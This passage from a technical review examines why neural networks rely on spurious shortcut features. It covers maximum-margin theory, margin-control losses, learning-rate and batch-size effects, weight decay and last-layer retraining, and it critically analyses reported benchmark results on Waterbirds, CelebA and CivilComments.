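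They also describe a statistical skew, which results from stopping training at a finite time. In the two-number model, the shortcut's contribution levels off while the core feature's keeps growing like log t. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's therefore shrinks to zero, as the maximum-margin result requires, but extremely slowly. For r = 0.95, the ratio reaches a tenth after about 5.6 million steps of size 1, and a hundredth after about 10⁶⁴.

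To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with an artificial shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They built a second dataset by repeating the copies that agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition does not change the maximum-margin classifier, but networks trained on the second dataset were more sensitive to changes in the shortcut. This held for a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Some reliance on the shortcut therefore depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label, even when the geometry of the data does not favour it.

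However, a positive weight on the shortcut does not necessarily cause errors. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to the geometric result with an example of a linear model that uses the shortcut somewhat and still scores 100% at test. The model fails on conflicting examples only if the shortcut contributes more than the core feature, so they set out to prove when that happens.

### A shortcut with memorised noise

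Puli and colleagues' task has 300 inputs. The core input is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The shortcut input is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the examples. The other 298 inputs are noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model got about 90% of aligned test examples right and about 30% of conflicting ones. It had used the shortcut to fit the aligned training examples and the noise in the conflicting ones to fit those. The core input alone would have given perfect accuracy on both.

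They explain this with a theorem about the maximum-margin classifier. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of conflicting ones, d the number of inputs and B the size of the shortcut. If n is large enough and

k < n/10,  d ≥ C₁k log(3n),  B > C₂√(d/k),

for certain constants C₁ and C₂, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does. On new conflicting examples, the classifier is then right at most half the time.

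This view is based on a comparison of the squared norms of different solutions. In an example dataset of 100,000 examples with 50,000 inputs, 100 of the examples conflict with a shortcut of size 20. A solution that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1.

Using the shortcut takes a smaller weight norm because the shortcut input is large. A shortcut weight of 1/20 gives every aligned example a margin of 1 and adds only 0.0025 to the squared norm. It also gives every conflicting example a margin of −1, so the noise inputs must add 2 to each of those margins. One way to do this is to multiply each conflicting example's noise vector by its label and by 2/d, then add the results to the noise weights. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about d, so each margin rises by about 2. This adds 4k/d = 0.008 to the squared norm, for a total of about 0.01.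 Correcting for the slight overlap between noise vectors raises the total to about 0.02.

Memorising is easy for the same reason as in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. When the input dimension d is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. An example's dot product with its own noise grows as d, while its dot product with another example's noise grows only as √d.

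A classifier could also combine the core feature with memorised noise, so the proof has to rule that out. Suppose the core feature contributes at least as much as the shortcut. Averaged over all the training examples, the two together add at most twice the core weight to the margin. The noise adds at most √(d/n) times the norm of the noise weights, because random noise largely cancels when averaged over many examples. Since the average margin must be at least 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

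‖w‖² ≥ 1/(4 + d/n) = 0.22.

This is about ten times the squared norm of the shortcut solution, so the maximum-margin classifier must rely more on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove their theorem with more careful versions of these two bounds.

The example has only half as many input variables as data points, whereas the analyses by Sagawa and colleagues and by Nagarajan and colleagues involve models with enough parameters to fit any set of labels. According to Puli and colleagues, the problem can therefore arise in ordinary logistic regression, where people normally use log loss without question.

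### How well the theorem explains the experiment

The theorem doesn't cover the experiment with 300 inputs. The constants in the proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 conflicting ones would need more than four billion inputs. These constants are very loose, as the example above shows, but the simpler calculation doesn't explain the experiment either. With k = 100, d = 300 and B = 10, the shortcut solution has a squared norm of about 4k/d + 1/B² = 1.34, which is higher than the squared norm of 1 needed to use the core feature alone.

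A standard large-sample approximation for Gaussian noise gives a better estimate of the maximum-margin classifier in this task. By this estimate, the core feature contributes about 0.99 to the margin and the shortcut about 0.09, so the classifier should get nearly every test example right. The failure therefore probably comes from a solution that training had not yet moved away from, or from one that a different training method tends to produce.

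The choice of optimiser could matter. Puli and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, in a version of the experiment with weight decay. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods change which solution training tends towards. Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar bias towards large margins, but a long-run bias doesn't determine where a particular training run stops.

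The version with weight decay fits the theory much better. For its 800 inputs and 1,000 examples, the approximation gives a shortcut contribution of about 0.61 and a core contribution of about 0.56, which implies an accuracy of about 51% when the correlation is reversed at test. Puli and colleagues observed about 50% with a very small penalty, where a penalised model should be close to the maximum-margin classifier. Accuracy was lower without the penalty. It was also lower with larger penalties, presumably because they made the model rely even more on the input that needed the smallest weight.

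Their model that scored 100% at test despite using the shortcut somewhat had 200 inputs, 198 of them noise. By the same approximation, the shortcut and the noise can fit all 1,000 training examples without the core feature only if there are at least about 256 noise inputs, so this model has to learn the core feature. A model can therefore rely on the shortcut even with fewer inputs than examples, unless it has too few inputs to memorise the conflicting examples.

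### Losses that favour equal margins

A model that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, but one that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to examples where the shortcut agrees with the label than to examples where it conflicts, unless it makes up the difference through memorisation. Puli and colleagues therefore propose replacing the bias toward maximum margins with a bias toward uniform margins.

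They prove that this works in their linear task when the number of inputs, d, is smaller than the number of examples, n. Requiring every training example to have the same margin b gives n equations for the d weights. Setting the core weight to b and all the other weights to zero solves these equations, and because the noise is random and n exceeds d, no other choice of weights does.

To push training towards such solutions, they use what they call margin-control losses, which fall until the margin reaches a certain point and then rise. Here ℓ(m) is the log loss at margin m, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function. The last column of the table gives the margin at which the loss is lowest for one choice of settings.

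| Loss | Formula | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m × (1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.28 for T = 1 |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, otherwise ℓ(2u − m) | 1 for u = 1 |
| marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + f(x)²) | 2.65 for λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ f(x)² | 1.18 for λ = 0.1 |

Spectral decoupling, from Pezeshki and colleagues, penalizes the model's outputs. The σ-stitch loss falls as the margin grows to a threshold u, then rises. With u = 1, it gives a margin of 3 the same loss that log loss gives a margin of −1.

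In the σ-damp loss, the factor 1 − σ(m/T) shrinks large margins before log loss is applied to them. To find the best margin, set u = m/T. The damped input is then T times

g(u) = u(1 − σ(u)) = u/(1 + exp(u)).

The derivative of g(u) is zero when 1 + exp(u) = u exp(u), or (u − 1) exp(u) = 1, which gives u = 1.278. At that point exp(u) = 1/(u − 1), so 1 + exp(u) = u/(u − 1) and g(u) = u − 1 = 0.278. The damped input therefore peaks at 0.278T, when the raw margin is 1.278T. In describing the loss, Puli and colleagues give 0.278T as the margin at the peak. But the version they used on real datasets multiplies the margin by 1.278 so that the peak falls at a margin of 1, which agrees with the derivation.

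This loss penalizes large margins only mildly. With T = 1, the loss is 0.56 at the best margin and rises towards log 2 = 0.69, its value for an undecided answer, as the margin grows. Confidently wrong answers still have a large loss, because damping barely changes negative margins.

On the linear task, all four losses brought test accuracy to or near 100% within 5,000 passes. Puli and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each. Its test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes with log loss, but reached 100% with the new losses.

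### Results on images and text

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over only two runs. For the first three columns, they used group labels on held-out data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. For the last three, they instead used accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) and Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), described earlier, infer the conflicting examples from a first model.

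| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | CelebA, no group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CnC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
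| marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All four margin-control losses beat ERM on all three datasets. With group labels for tuning, their advantage over JTT and CnC was clear on Waterbirds but small or absent on CivilComments. Without group labels for tuning, all four beat JTT and CnC on every dataset, and JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA and CivilComments.

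The losses are also faster to train with than JTT or CnC. On CelebA, a pass through the data took about 20 minutes, the same as for ERM, while JTT needed about 80 minutes on average and CnC about 180.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The standard deviation for ERM on CelebA was 9.4 points, about as large as its gap to spectral decoupling when group labels were available. More than three quarters of the examples in each dataset belong to one class, so Puli and colleagues gave each class its own settings, as Pezeshki and colleagues had done. Again, this may have helped the rare class directly. It also meant there were more settings to search when tuning the new losses. The search for spectral decoupling included 12 pairs of class targets for each of 8 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while the search for ERM included only the 8 combinations. Idrissi and colleagues used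 a wider search and got 85.5% on Waterbirds from ERM, higher than any figure in the table.

However, the new losses depended less on learning rate and weight decay. On CelebA, every margin-control loss stayed above 70% for all eight combinations of the two, while ERM exceeded 60% for only two combinations. For each combination, the researchers used group labels to tune the other settings of the new losses. They suggest that large learning rates and strong weight decay help ERM by keeping its margins from growing, which is one side of a wider dispute about learning rates.

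These are the developers' own figures, and independent replications are hard to find, but later theory supports the mechanism. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) studies losses whose minimum is at a finite score, including label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty. In a linear classifier, ordinary log loss pushed the scores towards infinity, while the regularised loss clustered them tightly around a target value. Puli and colleagues wanted this behaviour, though clustered scores on training data don't by themselves show which features produced them.

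Regularisation can also help when it constrains the network's internal representation instead of limiting the margins of its output. *Elastic Representation* (2025) adds penalties on the representation, one of which uses its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. It reports much better worst-group accuracy than ERM with weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA, with little loss in average accuracy. As the penalties grew on CelebA, accuracy on the minority groups rose until it passed the average.

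### Why spectral decoupling works

Spectral decoupling did at least as well as the other losses on two of the three datasets when group labels were available. Pezeshki and colleagues derived it to keep one feature from suppressing the learning of another, but Puli and colleagues argue that it instead works by making margins uniform.

They object that the theorem on gradient starvation assumes conditions that their linear task violates. The theorem requires different training examples to be nearly at right angles. But when two examples have the same label and the same shortcut value, their dot product is 100 from the shortcut, plus 1 from the core feature, plus a noise term. The noise term is positive about half the time, so about half of these pairs have a dot product above 101. Spectral decoupling still scores 100% at test time, which the theorem can't explain.

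The objection is right about the theorem, but the two explanations are more similar than they seem. In the analysis by Pezeshki and colleagues, the penalty also leads to equal margins if the network is wide enough to set each margin freely. But such a network can produce equal margins by memorising, so equal margins alone don't explain why it would learn the core feature. In a linear model with fewer inputs than examples, equal margins do imply that the model uses only the core feature, without any claim about how features interact during training.

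*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) offers another interpretation of spectral decoupling. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For a linear model on centred data, the average squared output is proportional to the squared norm of the weights on the whitened inputs. So if the penalty pulls outputs towards zero, as in the table of losses, spectral decoupling is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with an L2 penalty. In the task with 300 inputs, the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, and whitening removes that advantage.

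This interpretation also connects maximum margins with uniform ones. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, penalised logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which on whitened data solves

minimise the average of mᵢ² subject to mᵢ ≥ 1 for every example i.

The average is smallest when every margin is exactly 1, and a perfect core feature makes that possible. The maximum-margin classifier on whitened data therefore has uniform margins. The problem in the linear task seems to come from measuring a solution's size by the squares of its weights on the original inputs, which favours large inputs because they need only small weights. Maximising the margin is harmless in that task once the inputs are suitably scaled.

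### Imperfect core features and very large models

The case for uniform margins is strongest when the core feature predicts every label correctly. If some training labels are wrong, a model can give those examples the same positive margin as the rest only by memorising them or using some other cue. A preference for uniform margins might then encourage memorisation, which it is meant to prevent.

Margin-control losses seem to help in practice even when some labels are wrong or ambiguous. Puli and colleagues trained a σ-damp model on a version of CelebA with equal groups, where gender no longer predicted hair colour, and it reached only 89% accuracy on the worst group. Its mistakes included many pictures of blond people labelled "not blond". The margin-control losses still improved on ERM on the full dataset, and they also helped on CivilComments, which contains ambiguous labels.

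The explanation also depends on how quickly the slope of the loss shrinks. Log loss has an exponential tail, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which other tails lead gradient descent to the maximum-margin direction. Puli and colleagues say that losses with polynomial tails, such as 1/(1 + m^K), do not lead it there, but Puli and colleagues leave open whether such losses also favour shortcuts.

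A more serious problem is that uniform margins don't determine the solution when a model has more parameters than examples. Suppose the linear task had 20,000 inputs and still 1,000 examples, with r = 0.9 and a shortcut of size 10. Infinitely many sets of weights would give every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the set with the smallest norm, the shortcut contributes about 0.66 to the margin and the core feature only about 0.02, and noise makes up the rest on each example. Despite its uniform training margins, this classifier gets almost every new conflicting example wrong.

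Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin solutions aren't unique in such models. All their image and text networks had more parameters than training examples and used weight decay, and they take the improvement over ERM as a sign that this combination usually leads to a good solution. But the networks were also pretrained, so they probably already had features that responded to birds or hair. Such a network can give its training examples similar margins with much less memorisation than the linear model here, whose one core input is among thousands of noisy ones.

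## The view that confident mistakes can drive a model off its shortcut

The same gradients that hold back other features might also weaken the shortcut. A model that is confident in its shortcut gets almost no gradient from examples where the shortcut works, but makes confident mistakes where it fails. Barsbey and colleagues argue that these mistakes can come to dominate the updates and make a network stop relying on its shortcut, without group labels or a special loss.

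Confident mistakes can drive a model off its shortcut only if the model is more confident than the shortcut's accuracy justifies. In the two-number model, while the core contribution c is still zero, small training steps bring the shortcut contribution a to log(r/(1 − r)), where the two groups pull on the shortcut equally hard. Above that value, the conflicting examples pull harder. The table shows this for r = 0.95.

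| Shortcut contribution a | Loss on a conflicting example | Its gradient weight | Conflicting share of total loss | Conflicting share of gradient weight | Pull on shortcut | Pull on core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.73 | 18% | 13% | 0.219 | 0.292 |
| 2.94 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 0 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.998 | 99% | 96% | −0.048 | 0.052 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 1.000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | −0.050 | 0.050 |

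Doubling a from 6 to 12 doubles the loss on conflicting examples but leaves both pulls almost unchanged, because gradient weights cannot exceed 1. Conflicting examples make up 5% of the data, so they can pull the shortcut down with a strength of at most 0.05. The pull on the core feature is weaker at a = 6 than at the balance point because the aligned examples no longer contribute to it. In this model, overconfidence shrinks the shortcut but doesn't make the model learn the core feature faster.

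### How large steps produce overconfidence

Barsbey and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. With a large learning rate, a network's weights and output scores grow quickly. Networks usually learn the shortcut first, so they still rely on it while the scores grow. As a result, their mistakes on conflicting examples become very confident.

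Their main proposition describes a two-class network that always predicts the class the shortcut indicates. Suppose aligned examples have a margin of α and conflicting ones a margin of −β, and multiply all the scores by k. For large k,

(loss on conflicting examples)/(loss on aligned examples) ≈ (n₁ × kβ)/(n₂ × exp(−kα)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conflicting and aligned examples in the batch. The ratio grows like k exp(αk). For gradient weights, the same approximation gives n₁/(n₂ exp(−kα)), without the factor k, because the weight of each conflicting example levels off at 1. The conflicting examples still take over the gradient, but mainly because the aligned examples drop out of it. (The updates in a real network can still get larger, since the slope of the margin with respect to the parameters may grow with the weights.)

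The linear task from earlier, with a core input of ±1 and a shortcut input of ±10 that is right 90% of the time, shows how this might happen. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the shortcut contribution jumps to 20 after one step, far above the balance point of 2.2. The network is then almost certain of its wrong answers on conflicting examples, and the next four steps lower the contribution to 15, 10, 5 and 0.25. At 0.25, the aligned examples have large gradient weights again, so the sixth step raises the contribution to 12.9. The large steps keep disrupting the shortcut, but the core feature gains little. After six steps its contribution is 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for very small steps and the same total amount of training (number of steps times step size).

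The disruption may matter more in a deep network. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large updates repeatedly reset the parts of the network that use the shortcut, while the parts that use the core feature remain. They prove a version of this for a network that splits into a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder. As the scores grow, the gradient on the shortcut part becomes exponentially larger than that on the core part. However, they assume that the core part has already converged to a stable rule and gets no gradient from conflicting examples, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Qiu and colleagues instead assume that the shortcut part has converged.

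Some direct evidence for the resets comes from a ResNet-18 trained on Coloured MNIST with a large learning rate. Nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training. Neurons that responded more to the colour were much less stable.

### Experiments with learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues trained several kinds of network at a wide range of learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. They used the version of Coloured MNIST without flipped labels, at r = 0.975, and three other image datasets. Double MNIST, also at r = 0.975, puts two digits side by side, with the dimmer left digit as the core feature and the brighter right digit as the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR joins a digit, which is the shortcut, to a photograph, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 uses the type of image distortion as the shortcut. These last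 two datasets have r = 0.9 for the networks shown here.

Most networks trained at a constant learning rate, with no weight penalty, until they classified every training example correctly, including those that conflicted with the shortcut. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates on test data where the shortcut and the label are unrelated, except for CelebA, where it shows worst-group accuracy.

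| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Coloured MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| Parity strings | Fully connected | 55.3 | 85.7 |
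| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, often by a lot. On Double MNIST, changing only the learning rate took a ResNet-50 from getting most test images wrong to getting nearly all of them right. On Coloured MNIST, the learning rate mattered much more for the ResNets than for the fully connected network, perhaps because larger networks can more easily memorise the conflicting examples when the steps are small.

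The results for natural photographs are much weaker. For CelebA, Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual task. They used a pretrained network and a different optimiser. Even at the best learning rate, accuracy on the worst group was below chance.

One test of the mechanism measured the peak share of the batch loss that came from conflicting examples during each training run. For ResNet-18, runs with a higher peak share also had higher test accuracy, and the correlation was very strong across datasets. But the learning rate varied between runs and could have raised both numbers independently. A stronger test would keep the learning rate fixed and limit how much the conflicting examples can contribute to the loss.

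The timing of the benefit from a high learning rate fits an explanation based on early training. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 at various points. Keeping the high rate for only the first 1,000 steps gave almost all of its benefit. CIFAR-10 has no designated shortcut, but they found that networks trained with high learning rates relied less on image backgrounds.

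### Focal loss and other settings

Focal loss offers a way to give more weight to mistakes without changing the step size. It multiplies log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct label and γ is a number of zero or more. The gradient weight becomes

(1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γp log p).

Under focal loss with γ = 2, a wrong answer given with 99% confidence counts as much as about 355,000 equally confident right answers, compared with 99 under log loss. Focal loss therefore has the opposite effect to the generalised cross-entropy that Nam and colleagues used to train a network to rely on the shortcut.

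Barsbey and colleagues varied γ, from nearly zero to 25, and other common settings one at a time. The table gives the highest test accuracy a ResNet-18 reached for each setting. ASAM is an optimiser designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

| Setting varied | Coloured MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
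| Focal loss (γ) | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| ASAM | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty with a large learning rate | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Focal loss directly changes the balance between right and wrong answers, and it nearly matches large learning rates on two of the datasets. This is probably the best evidence that the balance matters in itself. On MNIST-CIFAR, focal loss falls seven points short, so large learning rates seem to have a further effect there.

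The learning rate doesn't stand out much on accuracy alone. Barsbey and colleagues favour it partly because it also made networks easier to prune, which is a separate goal. Momentum makes the effective steps larger and small batches make them noisier, so the results for both may reflect the same mechanism as the learning rate results.

The result for the L2 penalty is harder to reconcile with the view that confident mistakes drive a model off its shortcut. The penalty limits confidence by keeping weights small, yet it was about as effective as a large learning rate, and the two worked best together. This result fits the rival view of Puli and colleagues that both settings help by limiting the margins.

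### Batch noise

The randomness of small batches might also help. Li and colleagues model this with evolutionary game theory. In their model, each training example is a player whose gradient promotes either the core feature or the shortcut, and the player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. At the next step, more examples promote the feature with the higher payoff, and a few also switch at random.

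The theory predicts that when every step uses the whole dataset, all the examples end up promoting the shortcut. Few examples promote the core feature early on, so the average update does little for them. With small random batches, a batch that contains any of these examples has, on average, a larger share of them than the whole dataset does. Its update therefore does more for them, and under further assumptions all the examples end up promoting the core feature.

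The theory uses squared error and assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features. It therefore explains the benefit of small batches without relying on confident mistakes under log loss.

Li and colleagues compared training on the full dataset with training on batches of 128, using a two-class version of Coloured MNIST at r = 0.9 with added noise. Both networks fitted all the training data. After training, the examples' gradients grouped by colour in the full-dataset network and by digit in the small-batch network. Test accuracy was 97.1% for the full-dataset network and 98.1% for the small-batch network, but the test data had the same colour correlation as the training data. Even if every error fell on an image whose colour conflicted with its digit, the networks got at least 71% and 81% of those images right, respectively, so neither relied mainly on colour. Li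 and colleagues also report that shortcut bias, measured directly, was lower with smaller batches.

### A task where a stronger shortcut helps

If confident mistakes help a model escape a shortcut, making the shortcut more reliable could also help, because the model would become more confident. Chou and Hoang (2026) report such a case in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even.

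They used 16,384 training examples and tested on 2,048 lists that all conflicted with the shortcut. A run counted as a success if it got all of these lists right at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data. The table gives the share of successes among 30 runs with different random starting points.

| Transformer | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
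| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The successful two-layer runs at r = 0.9 first followed the shortcut, with near-perfect accuracy on aligned lists and near-zero accuracy on conflicting ones. Accuracy on conflicting lists then rose to 100%, in some runs after a few hundred passes and in others after more than 10,000. Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut first saturates, so that most of the gradient comes from the conflicting examples, and that a two-layer network has enough capacity to use this gradient to learn the correct rule.

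To measure this, they divided the size of the average gradient on held-out conflicting lists by its size on held-out aligned lists. At r = 0.9, the ratio was 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head models at the end of training. It was 8.84 in the one-layer, one-head models, but none of those escaped the shortcut.

The ratio in the trapped models is what we should expect from a model stuck at the balance point, where the ratio of the two groups' gradient weights is r/(1 − r). This is 9 at r = 0.9 and 2.33 at r = 0.7, where the trapped models had 2.37. The two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. At r = 0.9, the training data contain nine aligned lists for every conflicting one, so the larger gradients of the conflicting lists only just cancel those of the aligned lists.

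Amplification alone therefore doesn't get a model off its shortcut. The higher ratio in the two-layer models doesn't show that more amplification would. The ratio varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.7), and Chou and Hoang measured it at the end, after most models had already learned the correct rule.

### Failure to learn parity

The failures at r = 0.5 need a different explanation, because the shortcut then carries no information about the label. The two-layer, two-head models failed to learn parity but showed little sign of using the shortcut. On average, they put only 8% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in the unsuccessful runs at r = 0.9. The same architecture succeeded in all ten runs at r = 0.5 when the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, so it isn't too small to learn parity in general.

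A correlation between the label and whether the largest number is odd could help a network learn parity for a reason unrelated to confident mistakes. The sum is odd exactly when an odd number of its five terms are odd, so the network must detect whether each term is odd, including the largest. At r = 0.5, none of these five facts predicts the label alone, which makes it hard for the network to start learning. At r = 0.9, one of them does, and by learning to use it the network learns to tell odd numbers from even ones.

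This resembles the staircase functions of Qiu and colleagues. In their ordinary parity task, the shortcut couldn't help this way because it depended on entries that the core feature didn't use.

In the two-layer, two-head models at r = 0.9, the attention heads already distinguished odd from even numbers well when their reliance on the largest number peaked. They scored 0.80 on a measure with a maximum of 0.867, compared with 0.29 in the same models at r = 0.5. But the trapped one-layer models scored 0.74, so distinguishing odd from even numbers isn't enough to learn the full rule.

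Another of Chou and Hoang's experiments favours this explanation over saturation. The label was the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, so the two would agree by chance one time in three. The two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, in none at r = 0.33 and in 90% at r = 0.5.

At r = 0.5, a model that knows only the shortcut should give 50% probability to the class the shortcut indicates. At r = 0.15, it should give about 42.5% to each of the other two classes. The shortcut doesn't justify a confident answer in either case, so it can't saturate the gradients by itself. But the first number carries information about the label at both settings, though it carries none at r = 0.33.

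The benefit of a second layer is less consistent than the effect of r. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number instead, one-layer, one-head models succeeded in 50% of runs at r = 0.5, more than any two-layer model at any setting. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

They suggest that balancing the groups, which sets r to 0.5 in a two-class task, can be the worst choice. Their results support this for small networks that have to learn parity from scratch. But they didn't test any balancing method, and subsampling helped the pretrained networks on Waterbirds.

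Models that escape the shortcut also often return to it. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9 reached 100% on conflicting lists at some point, but 15 of those 21 later came close to relying on the shortcut again.

### Weight decay

That relapse is awkward for another proposal, which says that weight decay is what ends reliance on a shortcut. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, start from the idea that a network can fit the training data with either the shortcut or the core feature, and that the shortcut solution has larger weights. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network moves to the core feature. The predicted delay is proportional to

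(1/(ηλ)) × log(V₁/V₂),

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the decay, and V₁ and V₂ the squared norms of the shortcut solution and the core solution. If λ is too small, the shortcut persists, and if it is too large, the network learns little of anything.

Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on pictures without borders was highest with the weakest decay (58–69%), lower with intermediate decay (55–58%) and lowest with the strongest (26–44%). The theory predicts that intermediate decay should do best, and Truong and Truong describe the results as if it did. The predicted relation between delay and decay strength didn't hold either.

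In Truong and Truong's ResNet-18 tests, intermediate decay gave the highest accuracy. Without normalisation layers, accuracy was 60.0% with weak decay, 69.8% with intermediate decay and 49.5% with strong decay. With batch normalisation, the corresponding figures were 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute both results to features whose norms don't separate cleanly.

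The theory also contradicts itself. It defines the shortcut solution as having the larger norm, so that weight decay will push the network away from it. But to explain why the network reaches the shortcut first, Truong and Truong say that the shortcut solution has the smaller norm. If it does, as it can in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, weight decay favours the shortcut.

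## The view that the core feature is learned but left unused

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training often represents both the shortcut and the core feature well, and that the problem is mainly that the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If they are right, refitting the final layer on a small balanced dataset should be enough, without changing how the rest of the network is trained.

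The final layer of a classifier is linear. The earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of numbers z(x), 2,048 of them in a ResNet-50, and with two classes the final layer computes the score

f(x) = w·z(x) + b.

If some of these numbers respond to the background and others to the bird, the weights w determine how much each counts.

Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths. They then tested the models on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

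| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| r = 0.95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| r = 1 | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained at r = 1 was trained on no pictures of a bird on the wrong background. Yet when there was no background, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. Its score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the network does use the evidence from the bird, but the background often outweighs it.

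### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call their remedy deep feature reweighting (DFR). It starts with a network trained by ERM on all the training data, which requires no group labels. The next step is to discard the final layer, freeze the rest, and run a set of held-out pictures through the frozen layers to get z(x) for each. These pictures do need group labels. DFR subsamples them to equalise the groups. It rescales each feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fits a new final layer by logistic regression:

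minimise over w and b: average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·z + b))) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The penalty on absolute weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, which matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 pictures for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. DFR repeats the fit on ten random balanced samples and averages the weights. The only setting to tune is λ.

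| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
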